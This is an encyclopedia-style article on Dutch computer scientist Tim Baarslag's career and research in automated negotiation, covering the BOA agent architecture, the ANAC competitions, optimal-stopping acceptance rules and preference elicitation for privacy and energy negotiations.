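# Tim Baarslag: his career and research in automated negotiation, from Delft to CWI Amsterdam and Eindhoven

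## Who Tim Baarslag is and what automated negotiation studies

Tim Baarslag (born 1983) is a Dutch mathematician and computer scientist who works on automated negotiation, in which at least one party is a software agent. Such an agent is a program that makes offers and evaluates, then accepts or refuses, the offers it receives. Baarslag leads the Intelligent and Autonomous Systems group at CWI, the Dutch national research institute for mathematics and computer science in Amsterdam. He is also professor of Mathematics of Cooperative AI at Eindhoven University of Technology. Cooperative AI is research on AI systems that reach joint decisions with each other and with people.

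Baarslag studies how negotiators, whether people or programs acting for them, can decide what to offer, what to ask, and when to accept. The title of his doctoral thesis, *What to Bid and When to Stop* (2014), refers to offering and accepting. Asking became more prominent later, when he turned to agents that do not fully know what their own users want. In *Computers that can Negotiate*, a talk for a European young researcher's award, Baarslag (2017) gave a negotiation support system three jobs: to learn about both the user and the opponent, to generate bids, and to advise the user when to accept.

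Baarslag earned a master's degree in mathematics (2007) and a bachelor's degree in computer science (2008) at Utrecht University, both cum laude, and a master's degree in teaching mathematics at the University of Amsterdam in 2009. His mathematics thesis was on the complexity of recursive algorithms. He began working on negotiation in February 2010, when he joined the Interactive Intelligence group at Delft University of Technology as a PhD researcher. He moved to CWI in 2016, according to his old Delft page, *Tim Baarslag*, and also became a professor at Eindhoven on 1 June 2024, according to CWI's announcement, *Tim Baarslag appointed as professor Mathematics of Cooperative AI at TU Eindhoven*. His current home page lists posts at three Dutch institutions, in addition to visiting posts.

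| Period | Institution | Post |
|---|---|---|
| February 2010 to September 2014 | Delft University of Technology | PhD researcher |
| 2014 to 2016 | University of Southampton | Research fellow |
| From 2016 | CWI, Amsterdam | Researcher, now senior researcher and group leader |
| Alongside CWI | Utrecht University | Associate professor, part-time |
| From 1 June 2024 | Eindhoven University of Technology | Professor of Mathematics of Cooperative AI |
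| Visiting posts | Nagoya Institute of Technology; University of Southampton; MIT | Visiting associate professor; visiting fellow; visiting scholar |

Automated negotiation was about thirty years old when Baarslag entered the field in 2010. His thesis traces it to the early 1980s and to systems such as the Contract Net Protocol, in which computers share out tasks by inviting bids for them. Part of the motive was that people negotiate all the time and often do it poorly. They accept worse deals than they could have got, they get emotional, and some would rather pay the asking price than haggle. A program can haggle for them and consider far more possible deals than a person can. Other uses involve no human negotiators. The thesis mentions agents that balance the load on an electricity grid, route telephone calls or find parking spaces, and Mars rovers that negotiate over which of them is better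 equipped for a task.

### The standard setting

Most of Baarslag's early work concerns bilateral negotiation, in which two parties bargain over one or more issues, such as the price and colour of a car. An outcome is a possible deal, with a value chosen for every issue. The set of all outcomes is the negotiation domain, and it grows quickly with the number of issues. Ten issues with five possible values each allow 9,765,625 deals.

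Each party ranks the outcomes by utility, a number from 0 to 1 for how much that party values a deal. The usual way to compute it is a weighted sum. The party scores the value chosen on each issue, multiplies the score by the importance of the issue, and adds up the results:

u(ω) = w₁·e₁(ω₁) + w₂·e₂(ω₂) + … + wₙ·eₙ(ωₙ)

Here ω is the outcome, ωᵢ is the value it has on issue i, eᵢ is the party's score for that value, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. The formula takes little computation, but it treats every issue separately, so it cannot describe an employee who values a company car highly with an office job and not at all with a job at home. Other researchers use non-linear utility functions for such cases, which require more computation.

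The parties take turns making offers. One proposes a complete outcome, and the other accepts it, makes a counter-offer or, where the rules allow, walks away. This continues until someone accepts or time runs out. The deadline may be a maximum number of rounds or a time limit. Baarslag's thesis uses a time limit, so an agent that takes longer over each offer can make fewer of them, and neither side can tell in advance how many rounds there will be.

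A party's reservation value is what it gets if the talks fail. In the simplest version of the thesis's model, this is 0 for both sides, but a party with a good alternative has a higher one, and no rational agent should offer or accept a deal worth less to it than its reservation value. Some scenarios add time pressure through a discount factor d between 0 and 1. A deal struck at time t, where t runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the deadline, is worth its ordinary utility multiplied by d to the power t. With d = 0.5, a deal worth 0.7 at the start is worth 0.35 at the deadline.

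The negotiation problem largely depends on deadlines and discounts. Without a penalty for waiting, neither party has a reason to accept today what it might improve on tomorrow, and an agent could try thousands of proposals to find out what the other side likes.

### An example: salary and home-working

In the 2017 talk, Baarslag used a job contract as an example. He compared a full-time position at $3,500 without a car to an 80% position at $3,000 with one, and plotted contracts on a chart with one axis for each party's satisfaction.

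Suppose an employee and an employer have to agree on salary, which can be high or low, and on home-working, which can be much or little. The employee wants a high salary and much home-working, and the employer wants the reverse. Each side scores the value it prefers as 1 and the other value as 0. The weights differ, however. The employee gives salary a weight of 0.3 and home-working 0.7, while the employer gives salary 0.8 and home-working 0.2. There are four possible deals:

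| Deal | Utility to employee | Utility to employer |
|---|---|---|
| High salary, much home-working | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Low salary, much home-working | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| High salary, little home-working | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Low salary, little home-working | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The two sides want opposite things on each issue, but both can gain by trading one issue for the other. Both prefer low salary with much home-working to high salary with little home-working, since the employee gets 0.7 instead of 0.3 and the employer gets 0.8 instead of 0.2. The employee gives up salary, which matters little to her and a great deal to the employer, in exchange for home-working, which matters a great deal to her and little to the employer.

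Meeting in the middle can also leave both sides worse off than the trade. Suppose the parties could also choose a medium salary and a moderate amount of home-working, and each side scores both options at 0.5. This compromise looks fair, but it gives each side a utility of only 0.5.

A deal is Pareto optimal if no other outcome makes one party better off without making the other worse off. Of the four deals in the table, only high salary with little home-working is not Pareto optimal. The two extreme deals are, since any other deal would be worse for the party that got everything it wanted, so a Pareto optimal deal need not be fair. One standard for fairness is the Nash solution, which the thesis defines as the outcome with the highest product of the two utilities. Here that is the trade, with 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, compared with 0.06 for high salary with little home-working and 0 for each of the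 extremes.

Reservation values rule out more deals. Say the employee has another job offer that she values at 0.5, and the employer has another candidate whom it values at 0.4. The employee will then refuse both deals with little home-working, and the employer will refuse the deal that gives her everything, so only the trade remains of the four original deals.

### Why private preferences make it hard

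The two parties could settle quickly if they could both see the whole table. In the setting Baarslag studies, both know which deals are possible, but each knows only its own column of utilities. An agent does not know which issue its opponent cares about most, and it starts without any probabilities over what the opponent's preferences might be.

This matters because the employee might instead be facing an employer that gives salary a weight of 0.3 and home-working 0.7, perhaps because it needs people on the premises. An offer of low salary with much home-working is worth 0.7 to the employee in either case, but it is worth 0.8 to the original employer and only 0.3 to the new one. The employee can't tell from her own preferences which employer she is facing.

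She can try to learn it from the offers she receives, but these are poor evidence at first. Both employers would like to open with low salary and little home-working, which gives each a utility of 1, so she cannot tell them apart by the opening bid. The second bid may be more informative, because an employer that concedes as little as it can will give way on home-working if it is the original one and on salary if it is the other. Even then, she has to assume that the employer is not bluffing. An employer that does not mind home-working has some reason to pretend that it does, so that it can get something in return for allowing it.

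Negotiators who reveal their preferences give the other side information it can use against them. Suppose home-working can now take any value between little and much, with scores in proportion, and the employer finds out that the employee's reservation value is 0.5. The employer can then insist on the low salary and offer just over 71 per cent of the home-working she wants. That leaves her with a utility of 0.5, no better than her other job offer, while the employer's own utility rises from 0.8 to about 0.86. Negotiators who expect this keep their preferences to themselves, and if both sides do so, they may never find the trade that would have helped them both. For this reason Baarslag considered it generally unrealistic to design agents on the assumption that they know the opponent's preferences or strategy, as a number of earlier designs had done.

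The thesis opens with a story about the same problem, taken from Isaac Asimov's biographical encyclopedia and a management book by R.R. Gehani. In 1899 the inventor Leo Baekeland went to Rochester, New York, to discuss selling his photographic paper business to George Eastman of Eastman Kodak. He planned to ask for $50,000 and wondered whether he would get even $25,000. Eastman spoke first and offered a million dollars, which Baekeland accepted immediately. If Baekeland had spoken first, he might have sold for a twentieth of that. The deal presumably suited Eastman too, since he proposed it, but how they divided the gain depended on what each did not know about the other and on who happened to speak first.

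Baekeland's decision to accept was easy, but such decisions usually aren't. Suppose the employee has an offer worth 0.55 to her, just above her reservation value, and a little time left. If she waits, the employer's next offer might be worth 0.7, or it might be worse, or time might run out and leave her with her fallback. Mathematicians call this kind of choice, between a known offer and unknown future ones, an optimal stopping problem, and Baarslag would apply their methods to negotiation.

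All of this assumes, as Baarslag's thesis does, that the employee's agent at least knows her preferences. Real users rarely come with a list of weights, and eliciting them takes time and patience. Baarslag took up this problem after Delft.

### Designing the rules and designing the player

Researchers can improve how such negotiations turn out in two different ways. They can work on the protocol, the rules that fix who takes part, which moves participants may make at each point and what an agreement may look like. Economists call this work mechanism design. Researchers can also take the rules as given and build an agent that does well under them.

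The rules affect how a negotiation proceeds. Under the monotonic concession protocol, each new offer must be worth less to the party making it than its last, so nobody can harden a position halfway. If the rules allow only one take-it-or-leave-it offer, the negotiation becomes what game theorists call the ultimatum game. Shaheen Fatima and colleagues, whose work the thesis discusses, compared negotiating all issues as a bundle, in parallel but independently, and one after another, and found that the bundle led to the best outcomes. The job contract suggests a reason, since parties who must settle salary before they may mention home-working cannot trade one for the other.

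Baarslag's early work is about agents, and in his thesis he studies how a self-interested agent should play under the alternating-offers protocol. He uses this protocol throughout because it is simple and other researchers had already studied it widely. The agents have bounded rationality, so their limited time and computing power prevent them from working out a perfect strategy in advance. An agent must respond when its turn comes, but it is free to decide whether to hold firm or give way, and on which issue.

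This also means that negotiators still need good agents even when the rules are good. A marketplace's designer can choose its protocol, but a buyer who sends an agent there generally has to accept it, and the agent has to deal with whatever opponents it meets. By 2010 researchers had proposed many such agents, built on techniques from game trees to statistical analysis. They tended to test each agent as a whole and by different measures, so it was hard to tell which part of a successful agent made it succeed. At Delft, Baarslag separated agents into components for bidding, opponent modelling and accepting, a division he named the BOA architecture. He took many of these agents from ANAC, a yearly competition for negotiating agents that began in the year he arrived.

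## The Delft doctorate, 2010 to 2014: "What to Bid and When to Stop"

At Delft, Baarslag worked under Catholijn Jonker, his promotor (the professor responsible for a Dutch doctorate), and Koen Hindriks, his co-promotor. Both co-wrote most of the papers behind the thesis. In his acknowledgements, Baarslag thanks Hindriks for the freedom to pursue his own ideas and Jonker for the chance to attend AAMAS 2010, a leading conference on autonomous agents, in Toronto a few months into the job. He credits the trip with getting his research going. The conference hosted the first Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), a joint project of Delft and Bar-Ilan University in Israel.

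Agent K, from Nagoya Institute of Technology, won that first competition by a large margin, but the scores did not show whether it had made better offers than its six rivals, learned more about its opponents, or chosen better moments to accept. Baarslag, Hindriks and colleagues pointed out in *Decoupling Negotiating Agents to Explore the Space of Negotiation Strategies* that an agent may predict its opponent's preferences very well and still do badly because it concedes far too quickly.

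Agent Smith, Delft's own entry, finished last because a programming error made it accept any offer after two minutes instead of three. IAMcrazyHaggler, from the University of Southampton, scored at least 0.9 whenever it reached a deal, but 59 per cent of its negotiations ended without one.

### Genius and the competitions

ANAC ran on Genius, a software environment for building negotiating agents and testing them against each other. Baarslag described it in a paper with Raz Lin and Sarit Kraus of Bar-Ilan, who also helped organise the competition. Genius enforces the protocol and keeps score, so a programmer only has to write the code for receiving and making offers. It shows the researcher both sides' utilities for every possible deal, while each agent has access only to its own. By 2014 more than 20 research institutes used it.

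| Year | Place | Teams | Winner | New that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Toronto | 7 | Agent K | First competition |
| 2011 | Taipei | 18 | HardHeaded | Deals lose value over time in some scenarios |
| 2012 | Valencia | 17 | CUHK Agent | Private reservation values |
| 2013 | Saint Paul | 19 | The Fawkes | Agents may save what they learn between sessions |

From 2011 the participants submitted scenarios as well as agents, which reduced the organisers' influence on the result. Nobody knew the scenarios or the opponents in advance, so an agent tuned to a single kind of negotiation had little chance. The 2011 qualifying round consisted of 16,524 negotiations of up to three minutes each, which took five computers at Nagoya a month to run.

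The competitions also brought Baarslag many of his collaborators. Nicholas Jennings and Enrico Gerding of the University of Southampton co-wrote the analysis of the 2011 results, and their university held the 2012 edition. Baarslag later worked with Gerding there. Takayuki Ito's institute in Nagoya organised the 2011 edition, and Ito, whom Baarslag calls "my sensei away from home", hosted him there as a guest researcher.

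Baarslag, Hindriks and Jonker entered their own agent, Nice Tit for Tat, in the 2011 competition. It answered concessions with concessions and finished seventh of the eight finalists. Baarslag blames its willingness to adapt to the other side's demands. The runner-up, Gahboninho, first tested whether its opponent would adapt, and conceded less if it did. Baarslag's explanation fits the thesis's later finding that successful agents tend to take a competitive stance, but it concerns whole agents. To test such explanations, he needed to change one part of an agent and keep the rest the same.

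### Taking agents apart

The BOA architecture divides an agent into a bidding strategy, an opponent model and an acceptance strategy. When an agent receives an offer, it first records the offer and updates its opponent model. The bidding strategy then decides how much to ask for, say a deal worth about 0.7 to the agent. Many different deals may be worth about that much, so the opponent model helps choose a counter-offer by estimating which of them the other side would like best. Finally, the acceptance strategy decides whether to accept the opponent's offer or send the counter-offer.

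Many agents accept when the opponent's offer is at least as good for them as the one they were about to make. If the opponent is offering 0.72, there is little point in asking for 0.7. An agent using this rule has to prepare its counter-offer before it decides whether to accept.

Baarslag rebuilt existing agents in this form with Mark Hendrikx and Alex Dirkzwager, two master's students he supervised. They started with 21 agents from the first three competitions. Some were easy to separate into parts. Others had no opponent model, but could use one because they picked at random among deals of similar value to themselves. A few were hard to separate. In Gahboninho, for example, the opponent model was so specific to how the agent bid that the researchers left the two together. They omitted another finalist, ValueModelAgent, because its parts depended too heavily on each other.

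The researchers then checked that the rebuilt agents still behaved like the originals. They fixed the random choices, replaced the clock with a limit on rounds, and ran each original and its rebuilt version side by side against four predictable opponents. Every rebuilt agent made the same moves as its original except AgentMR and AgentLG, which decide whether to accept before they work out a counter-offer. In tournaments with a real clock, the average utility of an original and its rebuilt version differed by at most 0.015.

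With the parts separated, Baarslag and colleagues could look for better combinations. They kept each agent's bidding strategy and tried it with three opponent models and 15 acceptance conditions. Two agents that differ only in when they accept make the same offers until one of them accepts, so the researchers could test many acceptance conditions in a single negotiation. Testing more than 50 conditions this way added less than 5 per cent to the computing time.

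The researchers improved 16 of the 19 agents they tried. IAMcrazyHaggler, which originally had no opponent model, rose from twelfth place to fourth after they gave it one and changed its acceptance condition. Other gains were tiny, and some of the smallest may be luck, because the researchers picked the best combinations from the same tournaments they used to score them. The large gains are less likely to be luck, and most of them came with a new acceptance condition that Baarslag had derived from optimal stopping theory.

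### When to accept

Most agents used simple rules to decide when to accept an offer. Some accepted any offer above a fixed utility, and others compared the opponent's offer with their own next one. Baarslag first improved on these rules by experiment. His new rules used recent offers to estimate whether a better one was likely to arrive before the deadline, and even Agent K did better with them than with its own rule. He then asked whether he could calculate the best possible rule.

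Baarslag treated the decision of when to accept an offer as an optimal stopping problem. Offers arrive one at a time, and the agent must take each one or let it go for good. An early example of such a problem is the astronomer Johannes Kepler's search for a wife in 1613. Kepler interviewed eleven candidates and thought he had to decide about each before meeting the next.

The simplest opponent makes random offers, whose utility to the agent is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Let v(j) be the utility the agent can expect if it refuses the current offer with j offers still to come. The agent should accept any offer worth at least v(j).

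If no offers are left, refusing means no deal, so v(0) = 0. For larger j, suppose the agent already knows v(j − 1), and call it v for short. After the agent refuses, the next offer arrives and leaves j − 1 still to come. There is a probability v that this offer is worth less than v. The agent then refuses again, and can expect v from the rest of the negotiation. There is a probability 1 − v that the offer is worth more. The agent then accepts, and since such offers lie evenly between v and 1, it gets (1 + v)/2 on average. Together this gives:

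v(j) = v · v + (1 − v) · (1 + v)/2 = 1/2 + v(j − 1)²/2

| Offers still to come | Accept any offer worth at least |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.625 |
| 3 | 0.695 |
| 10 | 0.861 |
| 100 | 0.981 |

The agent should therefore be demanding at first and relax as the deadline approaches, which a fixed threshold cannot do. With two offers, the best fixed threshold yields 0.593 on average, compared with 0.625 for the optimal rule. With 100 offers the difference is smaller, 0.969 against 0.981, so the optimal rule helps most when time is short. In simulations against random opponents, it beat every agent from the first two competitions and scored what the theory predicted.

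The result also depends on what happens if the talks fail. Suppose one random offer were still to come for the employee from the earlier example, who holds an offer worth 0.55. If she would get nothing without a deal, she should accept, since 0.55 is more than the 0.5 in the table. But she has another job offer worth 0.5. Putting v(0) = 0.5 into the formula gives v(1) = 0.625, so she should refuse. Baarslag mostly left reservation values out of the thesis, though he noted that they would make agents less inclined to accept.

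Baarslag argued that an opponent's offers can look random to the agent that receives them, even though few real opponents choose at random. An opponent seeking a utility of 0.7 for itself may have many deals to choose from, and it does not know which of them the agent would prefer. In the 2011 competition, only a quarter of the moves gave the other side a better offer than the previous one.

But opponents usually do concede over time, so the range of likely offers shifts. Suppose the agent knows that the next offer will lie evenly between a and b, and let v again be the value of waiting beyond that offer. If v is at least b, the next offer cannot help, and v(j) is simply v. If v is at most a, the agent will take whatever comes, which is worth (a + b)/2 on average. In between, the formula becomes:

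v(j) = v + (b − v)² / (2(b − a))

With a = 0 and b = 1, this is the earlier formula again.

When the opponent's behaviour is unknown, the agent has to estimate these ranges during the negotiation. Baarslag used Gaussian process regression, a statistical method that predicts future offers from past ones and gives a margin of uncertainty. His first version did poorly. It used only the best offer from each stretch of time, so it overestimated later offers and held out for too much. He then assumed, more crudely, that each future offer could lie anywhere between zero and an estimated maximum. This version significantly outperformed every other agent that lacked advance knowledge of the opponent.

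The test favoured the method in one respect, because the opponents followed fixed schedules and ignored the offers they received, whereas a real opponent may harden or soften its position after a refusal. Baarslag called this the most important limitation of his model. The same mathematics can also produce optimal sequences of offers, a problem he worked on with Ito and others in the last year of the doctorate.

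### Which part matters most

Baarslag could now return to the question of why some agents win. With Dirkzwager, Hindriks and Jonker, he built 1,584 agents from every combination of 11 bidding strategies, 6 opponent models and 24 acceptance conditions. Each agent faced seven opponents in each of five scenarios, with up to 3,000 rounds per negotiation. The researchers ran each negotiation five times, for a total of 277,200.

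They then measured how much of the variation in the agents' scores each part explained on its own. Bidding strategy explained 58 per cent, the acceptance condition 12 per cent and the opponent model 4 per cent. Most of the remaining quarter came from how the parts worked together. For example, a good acceptance condition can make up for poor bidding by accepting a good offer from the other side.

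Agents with the best bidding strategy, taken from CUHK Agent, scored 0.79 on average, compared with 0.63 for those with the worst. Across acceptance conditions, average scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.75, with optimal stopping scoring highest. Agents without an opponent model averaged 0.69, and the best models raised this only to 0.72.

These percentages depend on which parts the researchers included. The bidding strategies ranged from competition winners to a textbook tactic that concedes early, so the choice among them naturally mattered a lot. The five opponent models all worked about equally well, so their low share means only that it hardly matters which one an agent uses. An agent may still gain from knowing what the other side wants. Baarslag similarly concluded that models that simply count how often an opponent asks for something already did surprisingly well, and he advised researchers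 to work on bidding and accepting instead.

The percentages also depend on the opponent. The researchers looked separately at four opponents that used the same tactic and differed only in how readily they conceded:

| Opponent | Bidding | Acceptance | Opponent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concedes almost nothing until the end | 77% | 5% | 1.0% |
| Concedes steadily | 68% | 16% | 1.4% |
| Concedes early | 60% | 23% | 0.7% |
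| Concedes very early | 42% | 45% | 0.4% |

Against a stubborn opponent, the agent has to make most of the concessions, and its bidding strategy determines how much it gives away. The opponent's offers barely change, so it matters little when the agent accepts one. A generous opponent keeps improving its offers, and an agent that accepts too soon misses the better ones. Against the most generous opponent, acceptance mattered slightly more than bidding. The finding that bidding matters most is therefore an average over a particular set of opponents, and a designer who expects generous ones should spend at least as much effort on the acceptance strategy as on the bidding strategy.

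The experiment also tested the idea behind BOA, that an agent's parts can be improved separately and then combined. This could have failed, since the best bidding strategy might have worked badly with the best acceptance condition. The researchers sorted the parts of each kind into high, medium and low performers and compared all 27 combinations. Agents with three high-performing parts had the highest average, 0.790, and those with three low-performing parts had the lowest, 0.608.

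### The 2013 win and the limits of the thesis

Baarslag's team used this approach in ANAC 2013. Their agent, The Fawkes, combined parts that had done well in early versions of these analyses, and it won against a field of 19 teams from eight institutions. A year earlier, The Negotiator Reloaded, a BOA agent by Dirkzwager and Hendrikx, had come third. The Fawkes's win shows that an agent assembled from separately tested parts could beat agents that other teams had built for the same competition, but one win cannot show how much was due to the architecture and how much to the designers' skill.

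Baarslag defended the thesis on 18 September 2014 and received the doctorate cum laude. Two committee members had helped design strategies that he tested. Victor Lesser had co-written Yushu, the 2010 runner-up, and Carles Sierra had co-developed the family of tactics in the table above. Delft nominated the work as an outstanding PhD thesis, and Springer published it as *Exploring the Strategy Space of Negotiating Agents* (2016).

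Baarslag acknowledged the work's limits. It covers only two-party negotiations and assumes that each party values each issue separately. Its agents can exchange thousands of offers, which people would never do, and many of the opponent models need hundreds of offers before their estimates are useful. The results may therefore not carry over to negotiations with humans, where emotions and culture also matter. The Delft group had already built a prototype for human users, the Pocket Negotiator, which could, for instance, suggest offers to a job applicant. Baarslag hoped that its users would one day choose their own bidding, learning and accepting techniques.

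He considered bidding the hardest problem that remained. Researchers could check an opponent model against the opponent's true preferences, but they had no agreed way to judge a bidding strategy except to try it against other agents. HardHeaded, which won the 2011 competition, still conceded according to a formula from 1998, and many agents relied on settings their designers had chosen by hand. RLBOA, a later extension of the architecture, instead learns a strategy by reinforcement learning, in which an agent negotiates many times and adjusts its behaviour based on the results.

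## Southampton and the first years at CWI, 2014 to 2019: finding out what the user wants

Baarslag's thesis did not address how an agent learns what its user wants. An agent negotiating for an employee, for example, has to find out whether home-working matters more to her than salary, and she may never have put a number on either. It can't ask her about every possible deal, because there may be millions. Baarslag began working on this problem at the University of Southampton and continued at CWI.

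Researchers call this kind of questioning preference elicitation. Baarslag and Enrico Gerding took into account that each question may help the agent get a better deal but also bothers the user. The agent therefore has to decide which questions are worth asking and when to stop. This resembles the optimal stopping problem from Delft, except that the agent can now choose the order in which it examines its options and return to an earlier one.

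### Bargaining over personal data

At Southampton, Baarslag worked with Gerding and m.c. schraefel on Meaningful Consent in the Digital Economy, a project funded by the British research council EPSRC. Websites and apps ask for personal data through cookie notices and permission pop-ups. Baarslag argued in the magazine of ERCIM, a European consortium of research institutes, that these take-it-or-leave-it requests fail to match people's choices to their privacy preferences. He hoped to replace them with negotiation.

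In the protocol he developed with his colleagues, a user chooses which data to offer, such as her contacts but not her browsing history, and asks what she would get in return. The service then sets the price, which it can work out more easily than she can. She can accept it, try another combination or walk away.

Bargaining with every app would take even more attention than clicking "accept", so an agent would have to do most of it. The agent would need to know how much the user minds sharing each kind of data, but it could not ask her about everything.

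### Pandora's rule

Baarslag and Gerding based their method for choosing questions on a problem that the economist Martin Weitzman solved in 1979. In the problem, Pandora has several closed boxes, each with a prize of unknown value, and she must pay a fee to open one. She may open as many as she likes, in any order, but keeps only the best prize. Weitzman's solution, Pandora's rule, determines which box she should open next and when she should stop.

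The rule gives each box an index. For a box with uncertain value X and inspection cost c, the index is the number z that solves:

c = E[max(X − z, 0)]

The right-hand side is how much Pandora gains on average by opening the box if she already has a prize worth z. A worse prize adds nothing, because she keeps the one she has. When z equals the index, the average gain equals the fee. She should therefore open the boxes from highest index to lowest, and stop once her best prize is worth at least as much as every remaining index.

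Suppose two boxes each have an average value of 0.5 and a fee of 0.08. The prize in one is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Its index z solves (1 − z)²/2 = 0.08, so z = 0.6. The other box contains either 0 or 1, with equal chance. Its index solves (1 − z)/2 = 0.08, so z = 0.84.

Pandora should open the all-or-nothing box first, stop if she finds 1, and open the other box if she finds 0. This earns her 0.63 on average after fees, compared with about 0.60 if she started with the other box and then made the best possible decision. Starting with the riskier box is better because finding 1 saves her the second fee, and she can still try the other box if she finds 0.

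### Choosing which deal to ask about

Baarslag and Gerding, in *Optimal Incremental Preference Elicitation during Negotiation* (2015), treated each possible deal as a box. The prize is the deal's utility to the user, and the agent opens the box by asking her about it. But a negotiator cannot simply take the best deal, since the opponent may refuse. If a deal has utility U, the opponent accepts it with probability p, and the agent expects to get α if the opponent refuses, then offering the deal is worth:

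p·U + (1 − p)·α

Until the agent asks about a deal, U is uncertain, and so is the value of this formula. The agent computes the deal's index from that uncertain value. It asks about the deal with the highest index if that index is higher than the value of the best deal it already knows. Otherwise, it stops asking and makes an offer, accepts one or breaks off the talks. Answers about one deal do not change the indices of the others, so the agent only has to sort them once each time it decides what to do.

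The questions are optimal only for a given α. The agent takes α from an existing bidding tactic because working out α's true value would mean considering every way the negotiation could continue, which takes too much computation.

Baarslag and Gerding give the example of an agent that buys software for a user called Alice. The talks are almost over, ending without a deal is worth 0.2 to her, and each question the agent asks her reduces her payoff by 0.2. The supplier has proposed deals A and B, and the agent could also propose deal C.

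| Deal | Agent's estimate of its utility to Alice | Chance that the supplier agrees | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Anywhere from 0 to 1 | 100% | 0.37 |
| B | 0.4 to 0.6 | 100% | 0.30 |
| C | 0.8 to 0.9 | 50% | 0.325 |

The agent asks about A first and never asks about B, although B has the same average utility and is safer. If A turns out to be worth more than 0.325, the agent accepts it. Otherwise it asks about C and then proposes C, whatever Alice says.

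The question about C is wasted, since the answer cannot change what the agent does. The agent asks it only because Baarslag and Gerding set a rule that it must ask about a deal before offering or accepting it, so that Alice would never end up with something worse than no deal. But C is worth at least 0.8 to her, so it cannot be worse than no deal. If the agent could propose C without asking anything, Alice would get 0.525 on average, compared with about 0.35 under the rule.

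Baarslag and Gerding tested the method in 200 simulated scenarios, each with ten possible deals. It did significantly better than the other ways of choosing questions when a question cost between 0.1 and 0.7. When questions were free, it did as well as asking about everything, and above a cost of about 0.65 it was best to ask nothing and walk away. The simulated users always knew exactly what a deal was worth to them, and the agent's initial beliefs about them were accurate, so the results are weak evidence of how well the method would work with people.

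### Testing an agent on people's own phones

The consent project did test an agent with people. For *An Automated Negotiation Agent for Permission Management* (2017), Baarslag, Alan and colleagues recruited 66 students, who installed an app on their own phones. The app offered them points in return for access to their contacts, text messages, photos, browsing history and list of installed apps, and they could exchange the points for money. To make the choice feel real, the researchers told the students they would publish the shared data on a website, but they never did.

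Each student went through eight rounds. In each round the app suggested which data to share and offered a number of points. The student could accept, or change the settings and give up ten points for a new quote. The app then showed the student a sample of the shared data and asked whether they were happy about sharing it or regretted it.

Half the students got random suggestions, and the rest got suggestions chosen by an agent using Pandora's rule. The agent treated each combination of data as a box, which it opened by asking the service for a quote, so it used the rule to question the service instead of the user. To estimate students' preferences from their behaviour, it sorted them into three types by how much they shared without regret, then used the choices of similar students in the random group to work out how much each kind of data mattered to them.

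After the first round, students made significantly fewer changes to the agent's suggestions than to random ones. They also rated the agent's suggestions as more appropriate, with a median of 5 compared with 2. But they reported about the same workload and requested slightly more quotes with the agent, 223 compared with 194. Baarslag and colleagues explained that the students did not know there was an agent and still checked every setting. The researchers also worried that a very accurate agent might discourage people from exploring other choices, which they called the "padded room effect".

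Dorota Filipczuk, whose Southampton thesis included this work, published a larger study with Baarslag, Gerding and schraefel in 2022. They added new participants to the earlier data, for a total of 132 students in four groups of 33. One group could only accept or refuse each request as a whole. The other three could negotiate, one starting from random settings and two from an agent's suggestions. In one of those two groups, the agent learned from each student's own choices, and in the other it used the three types.

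On average, students shared data over 2.5 times as often when they could negotiate. They regretted about 16 per cent of their decisions to share, with no significant difference between the groups. The type-based agent predicted 65 per cent of the final settings correctly, compared with 61 per cent for random suggestions and 59 per cent for the individual agent. But the individual agent improved over the rounds and overtook the others in the seventh.

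Sharing increased partly because of how the requests were designed. The take-it-or-leave-it requests asked for random combinations of data, so a student who was happy to share contacts but not photos had to refuse any request that included both. Students who could negotiate switched photos off instead. The group that negotiated without an agent also shared much more, so the increase was mostly due to negotiation itself, not the agents.

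The finding on regret is only partly reassuring, because people who share 2.5 times as often and regret the same percentage of those decisions regret 2.5 times as many in total. The students gave their answers immediately afterwards, before they could have experienced any consequences, and all of them attended one university. The study also can't show how real companies would bargain, because a random formula stood in for the service provider.

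### What a question is worth

Baarslag moved to CWI in 2016 and began working with Michael Kaisers on energy. That year he also helped develop energy-sharing algorithms for Schoonschip, a housing cooperative in Amsterdam, according to CWI's *Tim Baarslag wins NWO-Vidi grant to study AI for better procurement negotiations*. CWI coordinated Grid-Friends, a European project in which researchers designed energy management for homeowner cooperatives and planned to test it in an Amsterdam household community in 2018. Neighbours with solar panels and batteries can help each other, but what they are willing to trade depends on their habits and how much inconvenience they will accept.

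In *The Value of Information in Automated Negotiation*, Baarslag and Kaisers (2017) let the agent offer deals without knowing exactly what they were worth. A question is then useful only if the answer might change what the agent does. Their example again involves a user called Alice, whose agent can offer a neighbour either some of her battery capacity now, which is worth 0.7 to her, or some energy in 15 minutes, which is worth anywhere between 0.5 and 1. The agent can ask her whether the later deal is worth more than 0.75.

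If the neighbour is sure to accept either deal, the agent would offer the later one without asking Alice, since it is worth 0.75 on average. If Alice says yes, that average rises to 0.875. If she says no, it falls to 0.625, so the agent offers the battery capacity instead, which is worth 0.7. The two answers are equally likely, so asking raises the average to 0.7875, a gain of 0.0375. The agent should ask only if this gain outweighs the burden of asking.

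If the battery deal were worth 0.6, the question would be worth nothing, because the agent would offer the later deal whatever Alice said. The question is also worth less if the neighbour may refuse, and its value falls below 0.01 when each deal has a 50 per cent chance of acceptance.

In this method, the agent plans a series of offers up to the deadline for each possible answer, at each step adding the offer that most improves the expected result. Baarslag and Kaisers proved that this produces the best plan. The agent then asks the question whose value minus its cost is highest, rather than using Pandora's rule. It looks only one question ahead, so it may overlook a pair of questions that are useful together but not separately.

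In simulations on three scenarios from the 2012 competition, the agent outperformed others that asked whichever question would most reduce their uncertainty. It also did significantly better than an agent that asked nothing, as long as the penalty for each question was less than 6 per cent of the highest possible utility. Again, a simulated user answered every question truthfully. In both this paper and the 2015 one, the researchers chose the penalty themselves. To use either method, a designer would have to find out how much questions bother people and express this on the same scale as the value of a deal.

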